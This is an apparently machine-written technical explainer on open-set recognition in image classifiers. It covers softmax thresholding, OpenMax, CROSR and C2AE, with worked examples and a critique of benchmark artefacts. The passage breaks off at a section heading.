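# Rejecting unknown classes by reconstruction and by synthetic examples

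## The problem of unknown classes and the two generative answers

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into known classes, which have labelled training examples, while rejecting inputs from unknown classes, which appear only at test time. Most image classifiers solve an easier, closed-set version, in which every test image belongs to a class from training. Two families of open-set methods use generative models, networks that produce or rebuild images. Methods in the first family learn to rebuild images of the known classes and reject inputs that they rebuild badly. Methods in the second generate examples to stand in for unknown classes and train the classifier to recognise them.

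### Why a classifier always picks a known class

Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from a training set that contains only the digits 0 to 5. It has six outputs, one for each digit, so when shown a 7 it reports one of those six, quite possibly the 1. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a ten-digit classifier labels a letter as a digit.

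The last step of the network makes this unavoidable. For each known class j the network computes a raw score v_j, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(j | x) = exp(v_j) / Σ_k exp(v_k), where k runs over the known classes.

Suppose the 7 produces the logits 0, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0 for the digits 0 to 5. Their exponentials are about 1, 54.6, 7.4, 2.7, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 69.4. Dividing by that total gives 0.01, 0.79, 0.11, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.01. Because the denominator is the sum of all the numerators, the probabilities of the six known digits must add up to one, leaving no probability for "none of these". If every logit were 10 lower, as if the image fitted all six digits much worse, every exponential would shrink by the same factor. That factor cancels in the division, so the digit 1 would still get 0.79. Softmax confidence is therefore a relative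 score, as *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) puts it. It ranks the known classes against each other but doesn't show whether any of them fits.

The natural remedy is to accept the top class if its probability exceeds some threshold δ and answer "unknown" otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested this rule widely in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it became the usual baseline. Their classifier for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, assigned random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. Confidence can be badly wrong as a probability, as it was here, and still be useful for ranking. In about 90% of pairs made of one real digit and one noise image, the digit received the higher confidence.

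Thresholding works less well when an unknown resembles something known. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, note that only a small fraction of unknown inputs receive low probabilities for every class, and call thresholding a "relatively weak tool". Better image features may not fix this. On a dataset of aircraft variants, with half of the classes withheld, Chen and colleagues replaced an older encoder, ResNet-50, with DINOv2, a large pretrained one. The share of known images that the system accepted and classified correctly rose from 10% to 50%. But among unknown aircraft that the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence, the share accepted as known also rose, from 48% to 87%. These figures come from default thresholds, so a looser cut-off may explain part of the rise.

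### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's own proposal, OpenMax, adds the missing "unknown" output after training, without changing the network. It works on the activation vector, the list of logits v(x) = (v_1, …, v_N) that the network would otherwise pass to softmax.

For each class j, OpenMax first averages the activation vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly. The resulting class mean, μ_j, captures the pattern of scores across all classes. An image of a hammerhead shark, for example, also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, so an image that raises only the hammerhead score is suspicious.

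The next step measures how far genuine members stray from their mean. For each class, OpenMax takes the distances between the training images' activation vectors and μ_j, keeps only the largest (20 of them in Bendale and Boult's experiments), and fits a Weibull distribution to these. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, recommends this family for such tails. The fitted cumulative distribution is

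F_j(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_j)/λ_j)^κ_j),

where τ_j, λ_j and κ_j set its shift, scale and shape. F_j is close to 0 at distances that ordinary members reach and approaches 1 beyond the most distant of them. (Readers who look up the original should know that the printed algorithm lacks the leading "1 −", although the prose describes a cumulative distribution. Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018), in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, repeat the slip; the full form appears in *Advanced Vision Transformers and Open-Set Learning for Robust Mosquito Classification* (2024).)

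Finally, OpenMax moves score from the known classes to "unknown". For a test image at distance d_j from μ_j, it computes a weight

w_j = 1 − r_j F_j(d_j),

where the factor r_j is largest for the top-scoring class and falls to zero further down the ranking. Each known class keeps w_j v_j, and the unknown class receives the sum of what they lose, Σ_j v_j (1 − w_j). Softmax then runs over N + 1 classes. The system rejects the image if "unknown" wins, or if the winning probability is too low.

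The factor r_j is unnecessary when there are few classes, and Neal, Olson and colleagues set it to 1 in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*. With r_j = 1, suppose that F_j = 0.5 for every digit in the earlier example of the 7. The known logits are halved to 0, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and "unknown" gets the other half of the total, which is 4. After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 0.78, and the probability of the digit 1 has dropped to 0.11.

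Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from the 1,000 known classes of ImageNet (a large photograph collection), 15,000 images from other classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns optimised to attract high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than the best softmax threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It was particularly good at rejecting the fooling images, so the gain probably overstates its advantage on real objects from unknown classes. Bendale and Boult also concede that an unfamiliar species of shark may lie too near the mean of a familiar one for OpenMax to reject it.

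Yoshihashi and colleagues attribute the problem to the activation vector. Training teaches the network to tell the known classes apart but doesn't require this vector to preserve anything else about the image. Their method, CROSR, still uses OpenMax but measures distance on a longer vector that includes codes learned for reconstruction. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced G-OpenMax, which also uses OpenMax but adds generated images of "unknown" classes to the training set.

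### Four kinds of generative model

An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder E compresses an image x to a latent code z = E(x), a vector much shorter than the list of pixels, and the decoder G rebuilds an image x̂ = G(z) from the code. Training adjusts both networks to lower the reconstruction error, for instance the sum of squared pixel differences Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)². A short code cannot hold every detail, so the networks have to learn regularities of the training images.

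In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes z, usually as a mean and a variance for each entry. The training loss includes a penalty for departures of this distribution from a standard normal, so a random z drawn from the standard normal can be decoded into a new image. The loss also yields a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to an image, which some detectors use as their score.

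A generative adversarial network (GAN) pits a generator G, which turns random codes into images, against a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real. The discriminator's training raises the quantity

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

averaged over real images x and random codes z, while the generator's training lowers it. A conditional GAN also receives a class label and makes an image of that class. The basic design has no encoder, so finding the code for a given photograph takes a search through the latent space or an extra network.

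A diffusion model is trained to remove varying amounts of Gaussian noise that have been added to real images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and denoising repeatedly. It can also reconstruct an existing image by denoising a copy with some noise added. The noise limits how much information about the original is available for the reconstruction, as the short code does in an autoencoder. Light noise leaves nearly all of the original visible, while heavy noise leaves little beyond the coarse layout.

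### Scoring a detector and the common benchmark

Any threshold trades missed unknowns against rejected knowns, and nobody can say in advance how common unknowns will be. Researchers therefore mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random unknown gets a higher rejection score than a random known. Suppose three known digits have rejection scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two images of an unknown digit, 7, have scores of 0.3 and 0.7. The 7 with a score of 0.7 scores higher than all three known digits, and the other scores higher than two of them. The unknown therefore scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't measure whether the system labels the known digits correctly, so Neal and colleagues also report closed-set accuracy,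 the accuracy on known classes with rejection switched off.

Their 2018 paper also set the benchmark that most later work follows. MNIST, SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) each have ten classes, and a random draw makes six known and four unknown. For CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the classifier learns four non-animal classes from CIFAR-10, and the unknown classes are 10 or 50 animal classes from the related CIFAR-100. For TinyImageNet, it learns 20 of 200 classes and is tested on all 200. Every published figure is an average over five random splits.

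The table gives the AUROCs that Neal and colleagues measured for a softmax threshold and for OpenMax. The last column gives the softmax threshold's AUROCs with a more modern network, from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024).

| Setting | Known / unknown classes | Softmax, 2018 | OpenMax, 2018 | Softmax, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 / 4 | 0.978 | 0.981 | – |
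| SVHN | 6 / 4 | 0.886 | 0.894 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 / 10 | 0.816 | 0.817 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 / 50 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.902 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 / 180 | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.798 |

OpenMax barely improves on the threshold here. The gap on CIFAR-10 is 0.018, while each method's score varies by about 0.04 from split to split. A newer network helps far more, raising the score of the same softmax rule by 0.24 on CIFAR-10. The classifiers also differed on the known classes, with closed-set accuracies of 80% in 2018 and 97% in 2024. These differences make comparisons across papers unreliable. For example, *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) lists 0.938 on CIFAR-10 for its own method, which runs on a large DenseNet, next to 0.699 for Neal and colleagues' method, a figure from the 2018 paper, which used a smaller network.

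The number of unknown classes is a poor guide to difficulty. Neal and colleagues define the openness of a test as 1 − √(K/M), for K classes in training and M at test time. CIFAR-10 has an openness of 0.23 and CIFAR+50 has 0.73, yet in both years' results for the softmax threshold, CIFAR+50 is either much easier than CIFAR-10 or about as hard. The known classes in CIFAR+50 are always the only four in CIFAR-10 that are not animals: aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks. Telling these from unknown animals is easier than telling a known cat from an unknown dog, as the CIFAR-10 test can require.

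The protocol is still in use. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) treats CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 as standard, and *TriScore* (2026) includes splits with six known classes for MNIST, six for CIFAR and 20 for TinyImageNet. Softmax AUROCs on these splits are 0.961, 0.855 and 0.717, respectively.

### New classes and new appearances

Semantic shift occurs when an image shows a new kind of thing, such as a 7 given to the classifier of digits 0 to 5. A blurred 3 still shows a known class, but its low-level statistics have changed. These statistics describe image properties below the level of objects, such as smoothness, contrast, colour, texture and resizing artefacts. Many authors call this second change covariate shift, a term *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses to mean altered geometry or texture. Out-of-distribution (OOD)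 detection is the wider task of catching either shift. Open-set recognition concerns only semantic shift, according to *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), which introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark.

Covariate shift and semantic shift are easier to separate in a definition than in a dataset. Wang and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in P(X), the distribution of images, while P(C | X), the distribution of labels given an image, stays fixed. They define semantic shift as the reverse, a change in P(C | X) while P(X) stays fixed. This is hard to take literally, because images of a new class will also change P(X). In CIFAR+10, for example, vehicles tend to appear against sky, sea or road, while animal images contain fur and foliage, so a detector could score well by responding to texture. Bisgin and colleagues similarly object that the known and unknown classes in small benchmarks usually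 look so different that the task is closer to OOD detection than to open-set recognition.

### Rebuilding the known or inventing the unknown

Reconstruction provides an absolute measure of fit, which softmax lacks. One trains an autoencoder on the known classes alone, passes each test image through it, and rejects the image if the reconstruction error is too high. Softmax only scores the six known digits relative to one another, whereas a high reconstruction error can show that the 7 fits none of them well. The method relies on the view, reported by Sun and Dong (2023) in *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition*, that known classes generally have smaller reconstruction errors than unknown ones.

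Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, break that view into two assumptions. The first is that the autoencoder reconstructs new images of known classes as precisely as its training images, and the second is that it fails to do so for anything else. For a GAN, the corresponding assumptions are that some latent code closely reproduces each known image and that no code does so for an unknown one. Salehi and colleagues warn that the autoencoder's assumptions do not always hold. Even an otherwise perfect reconstruction gets a high pixel error if it is shifted by one pixel. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a detector that used reconstruction quality in 2016, and it beat the softmax baseline on some tasks but not others.

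The other generative answer is to synthesize examples of unknown classes, which turns the open-set problem back into ordinary classification. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) lists this approach beside reconstruction in its review of the field. The classifier gets an extra output for "unknown", and a generator produces the images used to train that output. Ge and colleagues generate them by mixing known classes in latent space. Neal and colleagues use counterfactual images, which are real images altered in latent space until the classifier no longer assigns them to any known class. In both methods, the synthetic unknowns have to resemble the unknowns that the classifier will encounter. Ge and colleagues state this assumption openly, reasoning that a system trained on English or Chinese characters will probably encounter other characters, and they do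 not consider colour photographs.

It is an open question what makes the reconstruction error large. The error is a sum over pixels, and its formula has no term for the object shown. In a purely linear autoencoder, halving all the pixel values of an image would cut its squared error to a quarter, although the image would still show the same thing. Deep autoencoders follow no such simple rule, but they minimise the same kind of sum. A large error on the 7 may arise because no 7 appeared in training, or because this particular 7 has thick, high-contrast strokes that would have been hard to reconstruct in a 3 as well.

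## CROSR: rejecting by the codes learned for reconstruction

CROSR (Classification-Reconstruction learning for Open-Set Recognition) trains a network to rebuild its input from latent codes. It decides whether to reject an image by measuring how far the image's codes lie from those typical of each known class, without using the reconstruction error. This avoids summing errors over pixels, but it is still unclear what the detector responds to, since codes that suffice to rebuild an image must record some of its texture and contrast as well as its object.

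### Why a classifier may discard the evidence

A network trained only to tell 0 from 1 could do so with a single feature, the presence of an enclosed hole. A 7 has no hole, so its activation vector would look just like that of a 1. The bar across the top of the 7 is visible in the pixels, but it doesn't help separate 0 from 1, so training doesn't reward the network for keeping it. OpenMax uses only the activation vector, so it cannot recover information the network has discarded.

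Yoshihashi and colleagues point out that training a classifier fits p(C_i | x), the probability of class C_i given an image x. Detecting an unknown requires knowing whether x is a plausible member of C_i, and a network can estimate p(C_i | x) well while encoding very little about x. If the network also has to reconstruct x, it must keep more of the image.

However, the code may not keep the information needed to detect unknown classes. The network learns to reconstruct only known classes, so a short code will favour the ways those images differ from each other. If no 0 or 1 in the training set has a bar across the top, the code may not represent one. Reconstruction probably preserves more evidence, but experiments are needed to show whether that evidence exposes unknowns.

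### A classifier with compressed side branches

An ordinary autoencoder passes its input through one narrow layer, which hurts classification because a good classifier needs wide layers to build up its features. Yoshihashi and colleagues therefore keep the classifier's main path wide and put the bottlenecks on side branches. They call this design a deep hierarchical reconstruction net (DHRNet).

The main path computes features in stages, x_{l+1} = f_l(x_l), where each f_l is a block of convolutional layers, and ends in the activation vector y. At each stage, a branch compresses the features to a code:

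z_l = h_l(x_l).

In the image experiments every code has 32 dimensions. The decoder then works back towards the image, combining what comes down from the stage above with the code from the current stage:

x̃_l = g_l(x̃_{l+1} + h̃_l(z_l)).

Here h̃_l expands the code back to the size of x_l, and g_l applies another convolution to the sum. The last step gives the rebuilt image x̃. Early codes can carry fine detail that later stages of the classifier lose, while later codes carry more abstract information. Nobody knows in advance at which stage an unknown will look odd, so the detector receives all the codes, joined into one vector z. Before joining them, the system keeps only each code channel's largest response across the image, so z records how strongly a pattern occurs but not where.

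The branches resemble the side connections of the ladder network, an earlier design, except that the ladder network's connections carry features to the decoder uncompressed. Compression matters because distances become less informative in long vectors, where points, including outliers, tend to lie at similar distances from their centre. Consistent with this, when a ladder network was tested on CIFAR-10, adding the uncompressed side features to the distance made detection worse than using y alone on all four outlier sets.

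Training minimises the sum of two losses with equal weight,

L = −log p(correct class | x) + ‖x − x̃‖₂,

over images of known classes only. (For text, a cross-entropy over words replaces the second term.) The extra task costs little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, closed-set accuracy went from 93.4% to 93.0% with a plain convolutional network and from 94.4% to 94.0% with DenseNet, a deeper architecture. Salehi and colleagues describe each code as minimising the reconstruction error of its own layer, but CROSR has no such term. It penalises only the error in the final image.

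### Distance from the class mean, not reconstruction error

CROSR uses its decoder only during training, to make the codes informative. At test time it doesn't need the reconstruction x̃ and sets no threshold on the error ‖x − x̃‖. Readers may misunderstand this because of the method's name and its place in surveys. Salehi and colleagues, for instance, introduce CROSR as following an idea similar to that of C2AE, which does reject images by how badly it reconstructs them. *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2020), which uses CROSR as its benchmark, describes CROSR's rejection rule correctly.

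The rule is OpenMax with a longer vector. After training, CROSR computes the mean μ_i of the joined vector [y, z] for each known class, and measures

d(x, C_i) = ‖[y, z] − μ_i‖₂.

The Weibull fit and the transfer of score to "unknown" are unchanged.

A small example shows how z can change the answer. Suppose the known classes are the digits 0 and 1, y has two logits, and z has only two numbers. Let the mean of digit 1 be [0, 6 | 2, 1], where the bar separates y from z, and the mean of digit 0 be [6, 0 | 1, 3]. An image of a 7 produces [0.6, 5.2 | 4, 3].

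The image's logits look like those of a 1. Their distance from digit 1's mean (0, 6) is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. If the Weibull curve for distances on y alone has scale 2 and shape 4, then F = 1 − exp(−(1/2)⁴) = 0.06, and OpenMax removes only 6% of the score for digit 1. The image lies so far from the mean of digit 0 that digit 0 loses its whole score of 0.6. After softmax, digit 1 has a probability of 0.97.

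Each of the codes, however, differs from its mean by 2, so the joined distance is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. Ordinary members also lie somewhat further from the mean in the longer vector, so let the scale of the curve be 2.5. Then F = 1 − exp(−(3/2.5)⁴) = 0.87. Digit 1 keeps a score of 0.65, and "unknown" receives 0.6 from digit 0 and 4.55 from digit 1. The probability of "unknown" is 0.98, so the system rejects the image.

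The calculation does not include how well the decoder would rebuild the 7. CROSR accepts or rejects an image according to how unusual its codes are, however well or badly the network rebuilds it. It therefore avoids one weakness of reconstruction error, which depends on how hard an image is to rebuild. But a 1 with very thick strokes might also produce z = (4, 3), and CROSR would reject it just as firmly, because the distance gives every entry of y and z the same weight, whether it concerns shape, stroke width or background.

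### The results

Yoshihashi and colleagues trained on all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and then added 10,000 outliers to the 10,000 test images. For MNIST, the outliers were Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets), random noise, and MNIST digits laid over noise. For CIFAR-10, they were cropped or resized photographs from ImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes.

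The score is the macro-averaged F1, which is the mean of the F1 scores for the ten known classes and "unknown". A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision (the fraction of images given the label that belong to the class) and its recall (the fraction of images in the class that are given the label). Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the rejection threshold, which was 0.5 throughout.

The middle column below shows OpenMax using only y, on a network trained with the reconstruction loss. This separates the benefit of the additional training from the benefit of the codes.

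| Known classes and network | Outliers | OpenMax, classifier only | OpenMax, DHRNet | CROSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain network | Omniglot | 0.680 | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| | Digits on noise | 0.720 | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| | Pure noise | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| CIFAR-10, plain network | ImageNet-crop | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.721 |
| | ImageNet-resize | 0.684 | 0.675 | 0.735 |
| | LSUN-crop | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.720 |
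| | LSUN-resize | 0.668 | 0.664 | 0.749 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | ImageNet-crop | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.733 |
| | ImageNet-resize | 0.688 | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| | LSUN-crop | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.714 |
| | LSUN-resize | 0.726 | 0.728 | 0.731 |

CROSR scores higher than OpenMax applied to an ordinary classifier in every row except pure noise. With the plain network on CIFAR-10, the gains range from 0.051 to 0.081. A classifier with 93% closed-set accuracy would score about 0.94 if it rejected all the outliers and nothing else, and about 0.56 if it rejected nothing and the outliers spread evenly over the ten classes. CROSR's best scores lie near the middle of that range. A competing method trained on counterfactual images scored between 0.635 and 0.650 on the same sets, no better than a softmax threshold.

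The gains with DenseNet vary more, from 0.005 on LSUN-resize to 0.075 on ImageNet-resize. With CROSR, the plain network does better than DenseNet on both LSUN sets, although DenseNet is the better classifier.

CROSR lost on pure noise, the outlier least like a digit, with an average F1 of 0.826. A system would score about the same if it recognised the MNIST digits almost perfectly but rejected none of the 10,000 noise images, labelling them all as one digit, say 8. Its F1 would be 2,000/12,000, or 0.17, for 8, zero for "unknown" and about 0.99 for each of the other nine digits, which averages 0.83. CROSR may not have failed this way, since other patterns of error could give the same average. But a plain softmax threshold also scored 0.826, and one known failing of softmax is its high confidence on noise.

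### Where the gain comes from

Yoshihashi and colleagues conclude that on natural images the reconstruction loss alone brought no gain, and that the detector has to use the codes explicitly. The CIFAR-10 results for their plain network support this conclusion. OpenMax scored slightly lower after reconstruction training than before it, and the whole improvement came when z was added to the distance.

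The DenseNet rows show the opposite pattern. On ImageNet-resize, the additional training raised OpenMax from 0.688 to 0.760, and the codes added only another 0.003. They added no more than 0.004 on any of the four sets. The result for MNIST against Omniglot is similar, with 0.100 of the 0.113 gain already present before the detector uses z. The figures have no error bars, so the smallest differences may mean nothing. The codes, which CROSR's authors consider essential, made a large difference in only one of the three groups of experiments.

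One reason may be that the distance makes poor use of the codes. In a further test on MNIST, Yoshihashi and colleagues replaced the distance from the class mean with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the training data. With the same codes, F1 rose from 0.826 to 0.979 on pure noise and from 0.827 to 0.976 on digits over noise. The codes therefore held information separating noise from digits that the distance had not fully used. But on Omniglot, the new detector lowered F1 from 0.793 to 0.702. A third detector, the isolation forest, scored 0.908 on noise and only 0.649 on Omniglot.

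Noise differs from digits in its low-level statistics, while Omniglot characters are new shapes drawn in similar strokes. The detector that was best at detecting noise was worse at detecting Omniglot characters, so the codes may not provide a single measure of novelty that works well for both. Nobody deploying the system would know in advance which kind of input to prepare for.

### Resizing artefacts in the CIFAR-10 outliers

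The four outlier sets for CIFAR-10 come from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced ODIN, a refinement of the softmax threshold. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so larger photographs must be cropped or shrunk to match. The "crop" sets contain random 32-pixel patches, and the "resize" sets contain whole images scaled down.

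Scaling down should blend neighbouring pixels. If the software merely picks out single pixels and drops those between them, it leaves jagged edges and speckle. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found artificial noise of this general kind in the resized ImageNet and LSUN sets and traced it to a faulty resizing procedure. To show how much it gives away, they built a detector that involves no learning of objects at all. It computes the total variation of an image,

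TV(x) = Σ (x_i − x_j)², summed over neighbouring pixels i and j,

and scores the image by how far this lies from the average for the CIFAR-10 training set. A noisy image has a large total variation, because its neighbouring pixels differ sharply.

This smoothness score reached an AUROC of 0.957 on resized LSUN and 0.905 on resized ImageNet. When Tack and colleagues made new versions with a sound resizing operation, the score fell to 0.441 and 0.528, close to chance. The new versions also use different photographs, so the resizing may not explain the whole change, but a drop this large leaves little doubt that resizing artifacts made the old sets easy.

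Some detectors rely on the artefact more than others. An ordinary classifier with a softmax threshold scored only slightly lower on the corrected sets, falling from 0.907 to 0.875 on LSUN and from 0.883 to 0.874 on ImageNet. Networks trained without class labels fell further. One trained to predict how far an image had been rotated fell from 0.892 to 0.777 on LSUN, and CSI fell from 0.975 to 0.903. CROSR's codes also come from an objective that does not use labels. The network has to record local texture to rebuild pixels, so speckle would probably appear in z even where it did not affect y.

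Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, had reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler detector. They modelled the colour values of single CIFAR-10 pixels with a mixture of three Gaussians and rejected images with a low likelihood. Average precision, which is about 50% by chance when half the images are outliers, was 99.0% on resized TinyImageNet, 99.8% on resized LSUN and 96.8% on cropped TinyImageNet. It was only 58% on cropped LSUN, where many patches are nearly uniform in colour, but a simple measure of edge strength raised this to about 87.5%. When they held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time as the unknown, the pixel model's average precision was 11.2%, barely above the chance level of roughly 10%.

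### The cropped sets and overlapping classes

Cropping avoids the artefacts of faulty resizing. CROSR with the plain network gained 0.061 and 0.063 on the two cropped sets, about as much as on the resized ones, so these artefacts can't account for the whole improvement.

The cropped sets have a defect of their own. The supplementary material to *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity* (2020) reports that every cropped image in ODIN's public repository is 36 × 36 pixels, including a black frame two pixels wide. The frame makes up about a fifth of the image. When it was removed, ODIN's AUROC on cropped LSUN fell from 0.978 to 0.946, but that of the Mahalanobis detector, which like CROSR measures distances from class means, rose from 0.732 to 0.915 in one of the comparisons. The frame's effect on CROSR is therefore hard to predict. There may have been none,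 because Yoshihashi and colleagues resized or cropped the repository's images to match CIFAR-10, and a central crop to 32 × 32 pixels would remove exactly the frame.

Another problem is that some of the ImageNet outliers belong to known classes. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) estimate that about 15% of the TinyImageNet test images belong to CIFAR-10 classes. They include Chihuahuas and golden retrievers, which a CIFAR-10 classifier should call dogs. The usual scoring counts that answer as an error and rewards the system for rejecting the dog, which it presumably does by detecting some difference between the two collections. When Yang and colleagues counted such images as known, ODIN's AUROC dropped from 0.998 to 0.888, and the scores of two newer detectors fell by similar amounts.

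Later papers have only partly acted on these findings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (2021) reports results for both the old and the corrected LSUN images. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) compares several ways of shrinking LSUN images, and the scores of leading detectors vary greatly with the method. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) removes 1,203 TinyImageNet images that overlap with CIFAR before testing. Resized LSUN is still used, though, for example in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026).

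CROSR's CIFAR-10 results are consistent with two explanations. The codes may reveal that a bridge or a classroom belongs to none of the ten known classes, or they may reveal that the picture was taken with a different camera, or cropped or scaled differently. Either would raise F1, and the paper has no test to separate them because it predates the corrected sets.

### Tests within a single dataset

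Drawing known and unknown classes from the same dataset tests semantic shift more fairly, because the classes share most of their processing history. Yoshihashi and colleagues ran this test on three image datasets, following the protocol of Neal and colleagues. CROSR's AUROC was 0.991 on MNIST, against 0.981 for OpenMax. On SVHN it was 0.899 against 0.894, and on TinyImageNet 0.589 against 0.576. The MNIST gain is about twice the variation between splits, while the SVHN gain is well within it. Counterfactual images did slightly worse than CROSR on MNIST and TinyImageNet and slightly better on SVHN, all by margins within the error bars.

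The best evidence for CROSR beyond handwritten characters comes from text, where image scaling and smoothness cannot affect the results. DBpedia sorts Wikipedia articles into 14 classes, and the network learned four of them. With all 14 classes in the test, CROSR had an F1 of 0.582, compared with 0.532 for OpenMax. With 12 classes the scores were 0.627 and 0.574, and with eight they were 0.765 and 0.729. When the test contained only the four known classes, both methods scored about 0.99. Vocabulary or article length could still help separate known from unknown items, as texture can in photographs, but all the items came from one source and were prepared in the same way.

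## C2AE: rebuilding the image under each class label

C2AE (class-conditioned autoencoder) rejects images by their reconstruction error, which CROSR does not use at test time. Its decoder receives a class label along with the image's code and is trained to rebuild the image well under the right label and badly under a wrong one. An unknown image has no right label, so the decoder should rebuild it badly under every label. C2AE's published AUROCs on photographs were far above those of earlier methods, but a later paper that shares an author with it reports much lower figures for C2AE.

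### A decoder without labels

*Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Oza and Patel, 2019) describes a simpler predecessor. A shared network turns the image X into a code, from which a classifier predicts the label and a decoder rebuilds the image as X̃. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the classification loss and the reconstruction error ‖X − X̃‖₁, the sum of absolute pixel differences. Oza and Patel then fit an extreme value distribution to the largest errors on the known classes, much as OpenMax does with distances from class means. At test time the system uses both the classifier's score and the probability that this distribution assigns to the image's error.

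In one experiment, Oza and Patel trained on 15 objects from COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects, and added up to 85 unknown objects to the test. As the number of unknown objects grew, the performance of a softmax classifier fell sharply, while the multi-task network's fell much less.

This network's reconstruction error doesn't separate unfamiliar images from hard ones. Its training includes no images that the decoder should rebuild badly, so the loss doesn't penalize the decoder if it rebuilds unseen classes well, as ordinary autoencoders sometimes do.

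### Freezing the classifier and adding a label

In *C2AE*, Oza and Patel (2019) separate learning to classify from learning to reject. They first train an encoder and a classifier on the known classes in the usual way, then freeze both. Only the decoder and a small conditioning layer change after that, so learning to reject cannot harm closed-set accuracy. However, the encoder's code, unlike CROSR's, may lack details that the decoder needs.

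The conditioning layer uses feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), a method of adjusting a network's features according to some extra input. The extra input here is a class label, written as a list with +1 for the named class and −1 for every other. If the known classes are the digits 0, 1 and 4, the label "4" is (−1, −1, +1). Two single-layer networks turn this list into a scaling vector γ and a shifting vector β, each the same size as the code z. The decoder then receives

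z_label = γ_label ⊙ z + β_label,

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry.

Suppose a handwritten 4 has the code z = (2, 1). If the label "4" produces the scale γ = (1, 0.5) and the shift β = (0, 1), the decoder receives (2, 1.5). If the label "1" produces γ = (0.5, −1) and β = (1, 0), it receives (2, −1). With shifting alone, a given label would move every code by the same amount. With scaling, the label's effect also depends on the code, which may help the decoder detect whether the two agree.

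### What the decoder aims at under a wrong label

For each training image X, C2AE decodes the code once with the right label and once with a wrong label chosen at random. The loss is

L = 0.9 ‖X − G(z_right)‖₁ + 0.1 ‖X′ − G(z_wrong)‖₁.

The term with weight 0.9 is the match loss, which rewards a faithful reconstruction. The other term is the non-match loss, whose target X′ is another training image from any class except that of X. The paper doesn't require X′ to belong to the wrong label's class, so if X is a 4 and the wrong label is "1", X′ could be a 0 or a 1.

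For mismatched pairs, the loss minimises the distance between the decoder's output and an unrelated picture. Sun and Dong describe this as maximising the error, but that is a different objective. To maximise the error, the decoder would have to produce something like a photographic negative of X, which would require detailed information about X that it doesn't need to match an unrelated picture.

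The decoder also cannot predict which X′ the system will draw. The median minimises expected absolute error, so the best output under a wrong label is the pixel-by-pixel median of the possible targets, a blurred typical image of the other classes. The decoder therefore has to detect whether the code and the label match. Given the code of a 4, it should rebuild the image under the label "4" and produce the typical image under the label "1". The pixels of X are equally hard to rebuild in both cases, but the error is larger under "1" because the label is wrong. Salehi and colleagues interpret the constraint as preventing a simple linear transformation from turning one class's code into another's, which should make it harder for the decoder to reuse its features on unseen inputs.

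The non-match loss makes the error sensitive to the label, but the error under a wrong label still depends on the image's stroke width and contrast. Most pixels in a median image of several digits are black, so suppose the decoder's output were entirely black, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A 7 in heavy strokes, with 150 white pixels out of 784, would have an average error of 0.19 per pixel. A 7 in thin strokes, with 40 white pixels, would have an average error of 0.05. A threshold between these values would reject the heavy 7 and accept the thin one.

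### Decoding once per known class

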